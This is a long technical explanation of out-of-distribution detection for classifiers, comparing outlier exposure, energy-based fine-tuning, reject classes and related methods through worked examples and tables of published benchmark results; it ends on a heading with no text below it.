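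A training step changes the logits only through the network's weights, so it also affects every other input that shares features with the airplane. A few training outliers can therefore help with outliers that were not in the training data, but they can also interfere with the known classes. For a labelled cat with the same three logits, the derivative for the cat logit is 0.867 − 1 = −0.133. With λ = 0.5, the airplane pushes the cat logit down about twice as hard as the cat pushes it up. If the network can learn a feature that distinguishes the two images, it can satisfy both loss terms. Otherwise the top probability settles at an intermediate value that depends on how common each kind of input is.

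### The original experiments

Lee and colleagues first tried the loss on a classifier for house numbers (SVHN), with CIFAR-10 photographs as auxiliary outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of house numbers, ordinary training caught 49% of outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs the network had not trained on. The confidence loss caught all of them. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two datasets, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers caught 99.8% of house numbers, up from 13.7%, but its detection rate on Tiny ImageNet fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. They concluded that house numbers did not cover the other test outliers, and turned to generating outliers close to the known classes.

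Hendrycks and colleagues instead used large, varied collections of real data, and named the method outlier exposure. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small web images, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. For higher-resolution classifiers, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 classes in the standard version.

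Hendrycks and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then for another 10 with the outlier term, starting from a learning rate one hundredth of the original. They set λ to 0.5 for images. They chose this value using noise and corrupted in-distribution images, such as photographs cut into patches and shuffled, without using the test outliers.

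| Known classes | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

FPR95 here is the percentage of in-distribution images that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of outliers. For the CIFAR-10 detector with outlier exposure, it was 9.5%. The classification error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start took longer but worked better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%.

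The averages somewhat overstate how well the method works on realistic outliers. Three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR classifier contain random noise or computer-generated blobs. On the other five, outlier exposure lowers the average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 from 70.0% to 53.3%. The method also helps little or not at all with some near outliers. When CIFAR-10 images served as outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. When the scene classifier was tested on 69 kinds of scene outside its 365 classes, FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. A likely reason is that ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, which can teach a network to tell scenes from objects but offer little help in telling one kind of scene from another.

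Outlier exposure also works outside image classification. For a classifier that sorts questions by type, training with Wikipedia sentences as outliers cut the false alarm rate at 90% detection of test outliers from 43.5% to 0.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried it on an image density model that gave house numbers a higher density than the CIFAR-10 images it had trained on. A density model has no class probabilities to flatten, so they used a loss that penalizes the model unless an outlier's log density is lower than a CIFAR-10 image's by a fixed margin. AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. The model now usually gave house numbers the lower density, but catching 95% of them still meant rejecting 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

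### The assumption behind the method

Outlier exposure assumes that the cues that separate the known classes from the auxiliary outliers also separate them from unseen outliers. As in the bell-curve example, the two groups of outliers don't have to resemble each other. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with photographs from the web as the auxiliary outliers, and its false-alarm rate for emojis and other icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. A network that has learned to tell house numbers from almost anything else can reject an emoji without having seen one.

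The assumption failed for the noise-distorted images described in the first section, because a cue that reveals noise does not help detect a clean photograph of something new. Easy cues of this kind also appeared in text, where the detectors improved after Hendrycks and colleagues made the auxiliary sentences look more like the training data.

Variety among the outliers makes it harder for a network to rely on one such cue. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100 and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which resembles AUROC but takes into account how rare outliers are. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Adding more classes made almost no difference. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if each class contributed all its images, going from 10 to 30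 classes also tripled the number of images, and the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Other results suggest that quantity matters less. A random 50,000 images from the 80 million worked almost as well as the larger sample used in the main experiments, which was about 1% of the collection. The exact source can also matter little. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia text with old books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.901.

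The location of the outliers also matters. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on two clusters of points in the plane, with 100 outliers scattered over a square 100 units wide. The network remained overconfident near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a square 40 units wide around the clusters, confidence was low everywhere outside the clusters, including the parts of the large square that contained no training outliers. In two dimensions, training on outliers near the known classes was enough to lower confidence on distant ones too, but this did not fully carry over to images. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network to detect, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise.

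### Energy-based fine-tuning

Like the softmax probabilities, the outlier term depends only on the differences between logits and ignores how large they are overall. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps this information. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Large logits give a low energy, so the in-distribution score is −E(x). The cat from the first section, with logits 4 and 1, has an energy of −4.05, and the airplane, with logits −3 and −6, has an energy of 2.95. Their energies differ by 7 even though their softmax probabilities are identical.

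A pretrained classifier can use the energy score without retraining. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that it lowered the average FPR95 (here, the share of outliers accepted) from 51.0% to 33.0%. They argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of in-distribution inputs. But cross-entropy does not determine the energy, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy without changing its loss. The benefit is therefore unreliable. In the plant-disease evaluation *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, the AUROC for telling diseased apple leaves from flowers was 0.415 with the maximum softmax probability and 0.404 with the energy score.

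Energy-based fine-tuning trains the network to produce a difference in energy. It adds two penalties to the classification loss:

λ × [max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²].

The first term penalizes an in-distribution input x if its energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalizes an auxiliary outlier x′ if its energy is below the margin m_out. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the margins that worked best were −23 for in-distribution inputs and −5 for outliers.

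Before fine-tuning, one of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images had an energy of −11.19 and an image of a house number had an energy of −7.11, while their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99. With margins of −23 for CIFAR-10 images and −5 for outliers, the CIFAR-10 image incurs a penalty of 11.81², or about 139, and the house number would incur 2.11², or about 4.5, if it were a training outlier. Each penalty drops to zero once the input is on the right side of its margin, so the penalties do not push the energies further apart after that. Liu and colleagues also tried a single penalty on the difference between the two energies, but the individual energies kept drifting.

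When an outlier airplane has the logits 9, 7 and 5, outlier exposure lowers the first logit and raises the other two, as in the table above. This only evens out the evidence across the classes. The energy penalty weakens the evidence for every class by lowering all three logits, each in proportion to its class's probability.

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, models trained with outlier exposure accepted an average of 8.5% of outliers on CIFAR-10 and 58.1% on CIFAR-100. With energy-based fine-tuning instead, the averages were 3.3% and 47.6%. The error rate on the known classes was slightly lower for CIFAR-10 and slightly higher for CIFAR-100. More than half of the CIFAR-100 gain came from the house-number images, one of six test sets, where the share of accepted outliers fell from 65.9% to 29.0%. The gain on the other five averaged about five percentage points. These results come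 from a single fine-tuning run for each model.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* found a larger advantage with far less auxiliary data. The classifier sorted apple leaves into five classes, and the auxiliary outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with confidence. Flowers served as near outliers.

| Method | AUROC on flowers | FPR95 on flowers | Accuracy on leaves |
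|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 0.415 | 100% | 93.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.826 | 84.7% | 93.6% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 0.952 | 21.2% | 92.3% |

The scale of the logits varies between models, so the evaluation replaced each CIFAR margin with the median energy that the ordinary classifier gave to validation images of the corresponding kind.

### Recent results

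Energy-based fine-tuning does not always outperform outlier exposure. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the auxiliary data. Outlier exposure accepted fewer test outliers (13.8%) than energy-based fine-tuning (18.2%), reversing the earlier result. The two comparisons used different auxiliary outliers, and the result may also depend on how well the margins suited the network.

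RecOE uses auxiliary outliers to shape the network's features instead of its outputs. It learns two subspaces, which are small sets of directions in feature space. One should accurately reconstruct the features of in-distribution inputs, and the other should do the same for auxiliary outliers. The score is the reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus the error in the in-distribution subspace. On CIFAR-10, RecOE accepted 4.4% of outliers as in-distribution.

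The comparison on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes, is less kind to outlier exposure:

| Method | Trains on auxiliary outliers | Outliers accepted (FPR95) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 75.2% | 0.767 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Yes | 66.9% | 0.799 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 61.9% | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 49.5% | 0.881 |
| RecOE, network frozen | Yes | 46.8% | 0.882 |
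| RecOE | Yes | 36.3% | 0.911 |

Mahalanobis++, a 2025 method that measures distances between normalized features, beat both older methods without training on outliers. This agrees with the 2023 benchmark, in which outlier exposure barely helped on 200 ImageNet classes. RecOE did better still, but part of its lead may not come from the outliers, because fine-tuning also raised classification accuracy from 68.7% to about 76%, and Mahalanobis++ used the less accurate network. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the subspaces, RecOE and Mahalanobis++ performed almost equally well.

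RecOE's advantage was greatest on near outliers, of which it accepted 41.2%, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++. On far outliers, Mahalanobis++ did slightly better, accepting 27.9% compared with RecOE's 31.5%. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues took both the known classes and the auxiliary outliers from the standard ImageNet classes. RecOE accepted fewer outliers than outlier exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but had a lower AUROC (0.808 against 0.858), so neither was clearly better.

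All these methods need auxiliary outliers, which may be scarce, such as when the text is in a rare language. *AP-OOD*, a method from February 2026 for models that summarize or translate text, works with any number of outliers, including none. These models have no fixed list of classes whose probabilities could be made uniform, so AP-OOD uses the vectors the model computes for each token, a word or part of a word. Earlier detectors averaged these vectors, which can hide an anomaly. For example, tokens at 1 and −1 have the same average as tokens at 2 and −2. AP-OOD learns weighted averages that emphasize informative tokens, and computes a squared distance d² between the averages for one text and those for the whole training collection.

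AP-OOD treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text at distance d is in-distribution. The cross-entropy loss is then d² for an in-distribution text and −log(1 − exp(−d²)) for an auxiliary outlier, with a weight λ on the second term. Minimizing this loss reduces d for in-distribution texts and increases it for auxiliary outliers. Without auxiliary outliers, the second term disappears. Shrinking the learned weights to zero would then minimize the loss by making every distance zero, so AP-OOD adds a term to prevent this. Training does not change the language model.

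The main test used a model that summarizes BBC news articles, with other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as test outliers. Without training on outliers, AP-OOD accepted 4.67% of them on average, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method. Its settings came from a validation set of auxiliary texts, so it still used some information about outliers. After training on 10,000 auxiliary texts from the web, it accepted 0.11%. Two earlier methods trained on the same number, Deep SAD and a binary discriminator, accepted 0.67% and 0.97%.

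English-to-French translation was harder. With 100,000 auxiliary texts, AP-OOD accepted 49.4% of outliers on average, compared with 75.3% without them and 55.0% for Deep SAD. But the effect varied greatly between kinds of text. The share of accepted outliers fell from 91.1% to 11.6% for passages from the Koran, but rose from 89.2% to 95.9% for legal texts and from 61.6% to 79.8% for medical texts. AUROC fell from 0.632 to 0.603 for legal texts and rose slightly for medical ones. The cues that separated the training data from the auxiliary texts evidently worked much better on religious passages than on legal documents.

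## How does a reject class work?

For K known classes, a classifier with a reject class computes K + 1 logits and treats the auxiliary outliers as examples of class K + 1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, which is −log p_y(x) for an in-distribution input x of class y and −log p_{K+1}(x′) for an outlier x′. Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier to spread an outlier's probability evenly over the known classes.

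Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace the idea to 1990 work on handwriting recognition, in which Ofer Matan and colleagues added a constant, e^α, to the denominator of the softmax. The constant acts as an extra output whose logit is α for every input. With α = 0, the probability of "cat" for the airplane from the first section, with logits −3 and −6, drops from 0.95 to 0.05, and the extra output gets 0.95. The real cat, with logits 4 and 1, still gets 0.94. A reject class replaces the constant with a logit that the network computes from the input. Object detectors have long used a reject class, called the background class, for parts of an image that contain nothing of interest.

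The effect of one training step differs from that of outlier exposure. Take the airplane from the previous section, with logits 3, 1 and −1, and give it a reject logit of 0. The derivative of the loss is p_k for each known class and p_{K+1} − 1 for the reject class. A step of size 1 has this effect:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.015 | 0.041 |
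| Derivative | 0.831 | 0.112 | 0.015 | −0.959 |
| Logit after | 2.17 | 0.89 | −1.02 | 0.96 |
| Probability after | 0.618 | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.184 |

Training with a reject class lowers all three known logits and raises only the reject logit, whereas outlier exposure raised the dog and truck logits to match the cat's. The outlier exposure loss reaches its minimum once the logits are equal, but the reject-class loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the reject logit and the others grows.

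### Three ways to reject an input

The simplest rule rejects an input when class K + 1 has the highest probability. Another rule rejects it when that probability, p_{K+1}, exceeds a threshold. An input with probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.35 for reject is classified as a cat under the first rule but rejected under the second with a threshold of 0.3. The threshold lets the user choose the false-alarm rate. The first rule has no such setting, and how readily it rejects inputs depends on the number of classes. If a hundred known classes split a probability of 0.7 about evenly and the reject class has 0.3, the first rule rejects the input even though it more likely belongs to a known class.

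A third rule ignores p_{K+1} and thresholds the highest probability among the known classes. This loses some information, although Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), who use the rule in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, argue that the reject probability adds none because a high value forces all the others down. Suppose one image gets 0.48 for cat, 0.47 for dog and 0.05 for reject, and another gets 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50. The rule gives both images the same score, even though the reject probabilities suggest that the first is probably a blurred animal and the second may well be an outlier.

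### The abstaining classifier

In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) made the main case for a single reject class, which they call an abstention class. They trained CIFAR classifiers with 100,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and thresholded p_{K+1}. The table compares their FPR95 with the published figures for outlier exposure on the same architecture. FPR95 here is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

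| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, reject class | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 4.8% | 2.0% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1% | 0.1% | 57.5% | 9.3% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 23.4% |
| Random noise | 0.7% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 13.3% |

The gains on scenes are large. On house numbers, the CIFAR-100 result had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across training runs, and the average AUROC was slightly lower than for outlier exposure (0.854 against 0.869). Some of the advantage may come from the training schedule. The published figures are for networks trained on outliers only during a short fine-tuning phase, and outlier exposure did better when Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from the start.

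Results on text were more mixed. With Wikipedia sentences as the auxiliary outliers, the reject class beat outlier exposure on all five test sets for a classifier of newsgroup posts. For a classifier of film reviews, it raised the AUROC on restaurant reviews from 0.927 to 0.997 but lowered it on image captions from 0.883 to 0.707.

### Several reject classes

Outliers are varied, so a network might represent them more easily with several reject classes than with one. *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) uses five reject classes for its ten-class classifiers and ten for its CIFAR-100 classifier. The auxiliary outliers have no labels for these classes, so the network assigns them during training.

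The network first learns the known classes in the usual way, then trains on a mixture of known images and outliers, with a weight of λ = 5 on the outlier loss. On each pass, if the most probable class for an outlier is a reject class, that class becomes its label for the pass. If it is a known class, the outlier gets a random reject label. For example, an outlier classified as a cat might be labelled reject class 3. Once the network gives class 3 the highest probability for that outlier, the label stays the same on later passes. At test time, the outlier score is the sum of the reject-class probabilities.

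The average AUROC over five sets of test outliers was 0.977 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.959 for outlier exposure, and 0.882 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.814. Nearly all the improvement was on far outliers. When CIFAR-10 images were the outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose only from 0.775 to 0.777.

It is less clear that using several reject classes helped. Mohseni and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 on CIFAR-10, and the standard deviation of the AUROC across these settings was only 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 it was 5.4 points, which seems inconsistent with their description of the effect as mild. They also argue that several classes allow better scores than one, but the scores they compared, including the sum, maximum and entropy of the reject probabilities, differed by less than one percentage point.

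The source of the outliers made a bigger difference on CIFAR-10. When Mohseni and colleagues replaced Tiny Images with the larger version of ImageNet, the average AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.904. The CIFAR images came from the Tiny Images collection, so outliers from that collection resemble them closely. Blending each ImageNet outlier with a little of a known image raised the AUROC only to 0.917.

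The reject classes also wrongly flagged some known images as outliers, evidently including many that the classifier would have mislabelled. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the error rate on the CIFAR-100 images that the detector accepted was about 12 percentage points below the original 23.7%.

### What happens far from the training data

A geometric argument also supports using a reject class. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

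Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, work out what this implies for distant inputs. Take an input x and multiply it by an increasing number α, which moves it away from the origin along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot return to a region it has left. There are only finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

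z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for class k in that region. The gap between the two highest logits grows in proportion to α, so the top probability approaches 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in the region, and even then a few special directions can escape. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not help, and neither does a reject option that thresholds the top probability, because the probability is high exactly where it should be low.

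A classifier can be more confident far from its training data than near it. Suppose a classifier with a single input x has logits −x for cat and x for dog, and that cats lie around x = −2 and dogs around x = 2. The probability of "dog" is 0.98 at x = 2 and 0.999999998 at x = 10, where there are no dogs.

Outlier exposure with outliers at x = 6 could make the two logits equal there, so that the difference between the dog and cat logits falls from 4 at x = 2 to 0 at x = 6. If the difference continues along the same line, it reaches −14 at x = 20, and the classifier gives odds of over a million to one that the input is a cat. To keep the classifier uncertain, the difference would have to bend at x = 6 and then remain exactly flat, but training on outliers at x = 6 alone does not require this.

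We can now add a reject class with the logit 2|x| − 6, which a network can compute from two ReLUs. At x = 2, the probability of "dog" is still 0.96. The reject class is as probable as "dog" at x = 6 and has a probability of 0.98 at x = 10. As x increases further, confidence approaches 1, as the theorem requires, but it is now confidence that the input is an outlier.

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, for networks in general, a reject class solves the problem if its logit is the steepest in every region that stretches to infinity. They expect training to produce this when the auxiliary outliers surround the known data, because the reject class then has the highest logit on every side and can keep it further out.

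Two experiments compared a network trained with uniform targets for outliers with one that had a reject class. The data lay in the plane, with two known classes drawn from round clusters centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). In the first experiment, the training outliers lay close around the clusters, and the test outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide. The network with uniform targets was highly confident on many distant outliers, whereas the one with a reject class recognised the test outliers. Changing the number of hidden units or input dimensions gave similar results. Replacing ReLU with the sigmoid, whose output is bounded, made the overconfidence less extreme. In the second experiment, the training outliers were also spread over the whole square. Both methods then worked, and neither was clearly better.

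Lee and colleagues had found that nearby outliers were enough to lower confidence everywhere, but they scattered theirs over a square around the clusters rather than in a thin band. Behaviour far from the data therefore seems to depend on details of the outlier sample. Vernekar and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not give the reject class the steepest logit everywhere. If the outliers in the one-dimensional example all had positive x, a reject logit that rises to the right and falls to the left would fit them just as well.

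How much this matters for images is uncertain, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and no image is infinitely far away. Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by factors large enough to make a CIFAR-10 network 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 8.1. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still over 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Training the network to give low confidence on noise images, including the most misleading variations of each one, reduced that share to 3.4%. Training without a reject class can therefore also reduce overconfidence within the range of real images.

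### Can one output stand for everything else?

The reject logit is a weighted sum of the network's final features plus a constant. It is high only when the features point in roughly the same direction as the reject class's weight vector. Outliers can differ from the known classes in many ways, so one weight vector might produce a high logit for only some outliers. Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class forces all outliers into one region of feature space, even those that have much in common with a known class.

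Thulasidasan and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory and respond with their benchmark results. The example on a line suggests why the limitation need not be severe. The two ReLUs compute the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the reject class has a weight of 2 on each. Outliers at x = 10 and x = −10 lie on opposite sides of the known data, but the same weight vector gives both a high reject logit. Earlier layers can therefore put very different outliers on the same side of a linear boundary. But they learn to do this from the training outliers, so a new kind of outlier may produce features that do not match those of the training outliers.

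Dhamija and colleagues compared a reject class to the uniform targets that outlier exposure uses. The table shows the percentage of known images that each method accepted and labelled correctly when it accepted 1% of the test outliers.

| Known classes | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary softmax | Reject class | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Latin letters | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% |
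| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half of CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% |

Dhamija and colleagues found that the reject class did much worse than uniform targets on digits. They had given the digit network only two final features so that they could plot them, which meant that ten digits and a reject class had to share a plane. Their CIFAR-10 network had 1,024 features, and with it the two methods were about equal on CIFAR-100 and the reject class was better on house numbers. The crowding problem therefore seems to come largely from having too few features.

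Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that a "none" class can work in practice. They ask whether it should mean all other possible images, including static, or only other natural photographs. Under either definition, a finite sample has to capture the diversity of the class, and they expect this to take a much more complex model. Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, found that their reject class varied so much that it was hard to fit, even though all its images came from other known classes.

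A reject class can work without a common structure of its own if the known classes have one. In the example on a line, the outliers on the left and right share only their distance from the known data, which is enough. But the network learns this shared property only if it needs it to separate the training outliers from the known data. Otherwise it can rely on features peculiar to those outliers. Shafaei and colleagues trained binary classifiers to separate a known dataset from one outlier dataset. The classifiers did this almost perfectly, but their average accuracy was 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. They had no reject class and were usually trained against a single, fairly uniform dataset, so the result is better evidence that narrow outlier samples are risky than that reject classes are limited.

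The number of dimensions is a harder problem. As with the samples in Garov and Chaudhuri's guarantee, the number of outliers needed to cover a region multiplies with every added dimension. Surrounding the known data takes fewer outliers than covering the whole region, but the number still grows too fast. In a grid of equal cells, each cell has 8 neighbours in the plane and 59,048 in ten dimensions. Pixel space has far more than ten dimensions, so no collection of outliers can surround the known images there.

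Shafaei and colleagues conclude that a "none" class may do reasonably well on low-dimensional problems but becomes less viable as the dimension grows, though they did not train one to test this. Later CIFAR results show that a reject class can work in 3,072 dimensions when the test outliers are also mostly photographs, which occupy a tiny part of that space. The geometric argument is no reason to expect the same for other kinds of input.

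### The outlier frequency built into the class

A reject probability, like a binary discriminator's output, depends on how common outliers were in training. A perfectly trained network gives each input odds of being an outlier that are proportional to the ratio of outliers to known inputs in the training data.

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of known inputs and outliers gives an image probabilities of 0.08 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.90 for reject. The odds that the image is an outlier are 9 to 1. If outliers are 100 times rarer than known inputs in use, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, and the reject probability becomes 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08. The probability of cat rises to about 0.73. A rule that picks the most probable class would reject the image before this adjustment and classify it as a cat afterwards. The adjustment doesn't change how inputs rank by reject probability, so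 AUROC does not reveal that the probabilities need adjusting.

The correction does not require retraining. It adds

log(outlier odds in use) − log(outlier odds in training)

to the reject logit, which in this case is log(1/100) − log 1 = −4.6. Sharma and colleagues used the same principle in the opposite direction. They trained several classifiers, each responsible for some of the classes, with images of all other classes as rejects. There were far too many rejects, so they left most of them out of training and afterwards added the logarithm of the undersampling ratio to the reject logit. If training uses one reject in ten, the correction is log 10, or 2.3.

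Weighting the outlier loss has the same effect as changing how often outliers appear in training. Mohseni and colleagues' weight of 5 works like training with five outliers for every known image. Thulasidasan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method has no such weight to tune, but the number of outliers has the same effect. With 100,000 outliers and 50,000 CIFAR images, the training odds of an outlier are 2 to 1 if the network sees every image equally often. If outliers are 100 times rarer than known inputs when the network is used, the reject logit would need a correction of −log 200, or −5.3.

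The correction assumes that only the frequency of outliers has changed. Outliers in deployment must come from the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers, known inputs must be distributed as before, and the network's probabilities must have been accurate before the correction. The correction also requires knowing how common outliers are in deployment. In the bell-curve example, the detector trained on N(4, 1) gave log odds of −24 to a typical outlier from N(−4, 1), and adjusting them by 4.6 in either direction would still leave them far below zero. When a new kind of outlier appears, a reject probability of 0.9 can still serve as a score, but there is no longer any reason to interpret it as a 90% chance that the input is an outlier.

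### Why comparisons with outlier exposure disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers with a reject class benefited from auxiliary outliers but were "not as competitive" as outlier exposure with the usual K outputs. They gave no figures for this comparison. Lee and colleagues also got worse results with a reject class. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that this was because the generated outliers in that experiment did not cover the whole boundary of the known data.

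The larger comparison by Bisgin and colleagues, on three sets of ImageNet classes, also favoured uniform targets. However, it weighted outliers differently for the two methods. For the reject class, Bisgin and colleagues weighted the loss so that every class counted equally, following *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2022), which introduced the test. With 100 known classes, all the outliers together would count for only 1/101 of the loss. With uniform targets, each outlier counted as much as a known image. The detectors also ignored the reject probability and thresholded only the known classes. These choices may therefore explain the result as much as the reject class itself does. Both methods did well on new images from the outlier classes used in training, but often did poorly on unseen outlier classes.

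Recent work favours a reject class when some known classes are much more common than others. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) argues that the uniform target is a poor choice for such data. If cats are 100 times as common as lynxes in the training data, a classifier with no other information should favour "cat" by 100 to 1. The uniform target instead raises the probability of "lynx" on every outlier, which can make real lynxes harder to tell from outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested using class frequencies as the target in such cases. A reject class removes the need to decide how to divide an outlier's probability among the known classes.

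The reject class still competes with every known class in the same softmax, so its boundary depends partly on how the network separates the known classes from each other. *MARVEL* (2026), another method for unequal classes, therefore keeps the reject class but adds a separate two-way output, trained on the same features, that only separates known inputs from outliers.

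## Do these methods estimate the same thing?

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared outlier exposure, energy-based fine-tuning and the reject class by working out what each method would learn from unlimited data, then training all three under nearly identical conditions.

Although their losses differ, in theory all of these methods estimate p(in|x), the probability that x is in-distribution rather than an auxiliary outlier. Some combine it with the top class probability t(x), the highest probability of any known class assuming that x is in-distribution.

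### Three scores

A perfectly trained classifier with a reject class gives every class its true probability. The reject class gets 1 − p(in|x), and the known classes divide up the rest. One minus the reject probability is therefore

s1(x) = p(in|x),

the same score as a binary discriminator. Some detectors use the highest probability among the known classes instead, which is

s2(x) = p(in|x) × t(x).

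Outlier exposure has to divide the outliers' probability among the known classes. In-distribution inputs around x carry a class label, outliers carry a uniform target, and cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target. Class k therefore gets p(in|x)p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x))/K, and the maximum softmax probability is

s3(x) = p(in|x) × (t(x) − 1/K) + 1/K.

Weighting the outlier loss works like changing the number of outliers, as it does with a reject class. With λ = 0.5, p(in|x) is the same as it would be with one outlier for every two known inputs.

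Energy-based fine-tuning uses a quite different loss but ranks inputs exactly as s1 does. At an input x, the average penalty weights the in-distribution term by p = p(in|x) and the outlier term by 1 − p. Between the two margins, this average is smallest at E = p × m_in + (1 − p) × m_out. With m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, an input with even odds of being an outlier gets an energy of −14. The ranking matches because the in-distribution score −E increases linearly with p. The classification loss doesn't change this, because it does not determine the energy.

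### Three inputs, three rankings

Suppose a classifier has two known classes, cat and dog. Input A has a 40% chance of being an outlier, but if it isn't one, it is almost certainly a cat. Input B is certainly a cat or a dog, but the image is too blurred to tell which. Input C is probably a cat or a dog, and is even harder to label than B.

| Input | Probability of being in-distribution | Top class probability | s1 | s2 | s3 |
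|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.794 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.65 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.540 | 0.590 |

Each score ranks the inputs differently. B comes first under s1 and s2, but A comes first under s3. With a threshold of 0.7, outlier exposure rejects the blurred animal and accepts the input that has a 40% chance of being an outlier. Outlier exposure trains the model to give outliers equal class probabilities, so an input from a known class also looks like an outlier if its class probabilities are nearly equal.

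s2 and s3 differ because of the subtracted 1/K, which matters less as the number of classes grows. If A and B kept the same two probabilities in a classifier with eight or more classes, B would come first under s3 as well.

Bitterwolf and colleagues give an example in which s3 fails completely. One-euro coins have a common side and a side that differs between countries. A classifier has to name the issuing country from a photograph of one side. Half of its training photographs show the common side, and poker chips serve as auxiliary outliers. For the common side, the best prediction is 1/K for each of the K countries, which is also the target for a poker chip. Outlier exposure therefore gives the common side and the chips the same score, even though a binary discriminator could easily tell coins from chips. A threshold that accepts 95% of the coins has to accept all the chips. Under s2, the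 common side still scores 1/K but a chip scores zero, so a threshold can separate them.

### A controlled comparison

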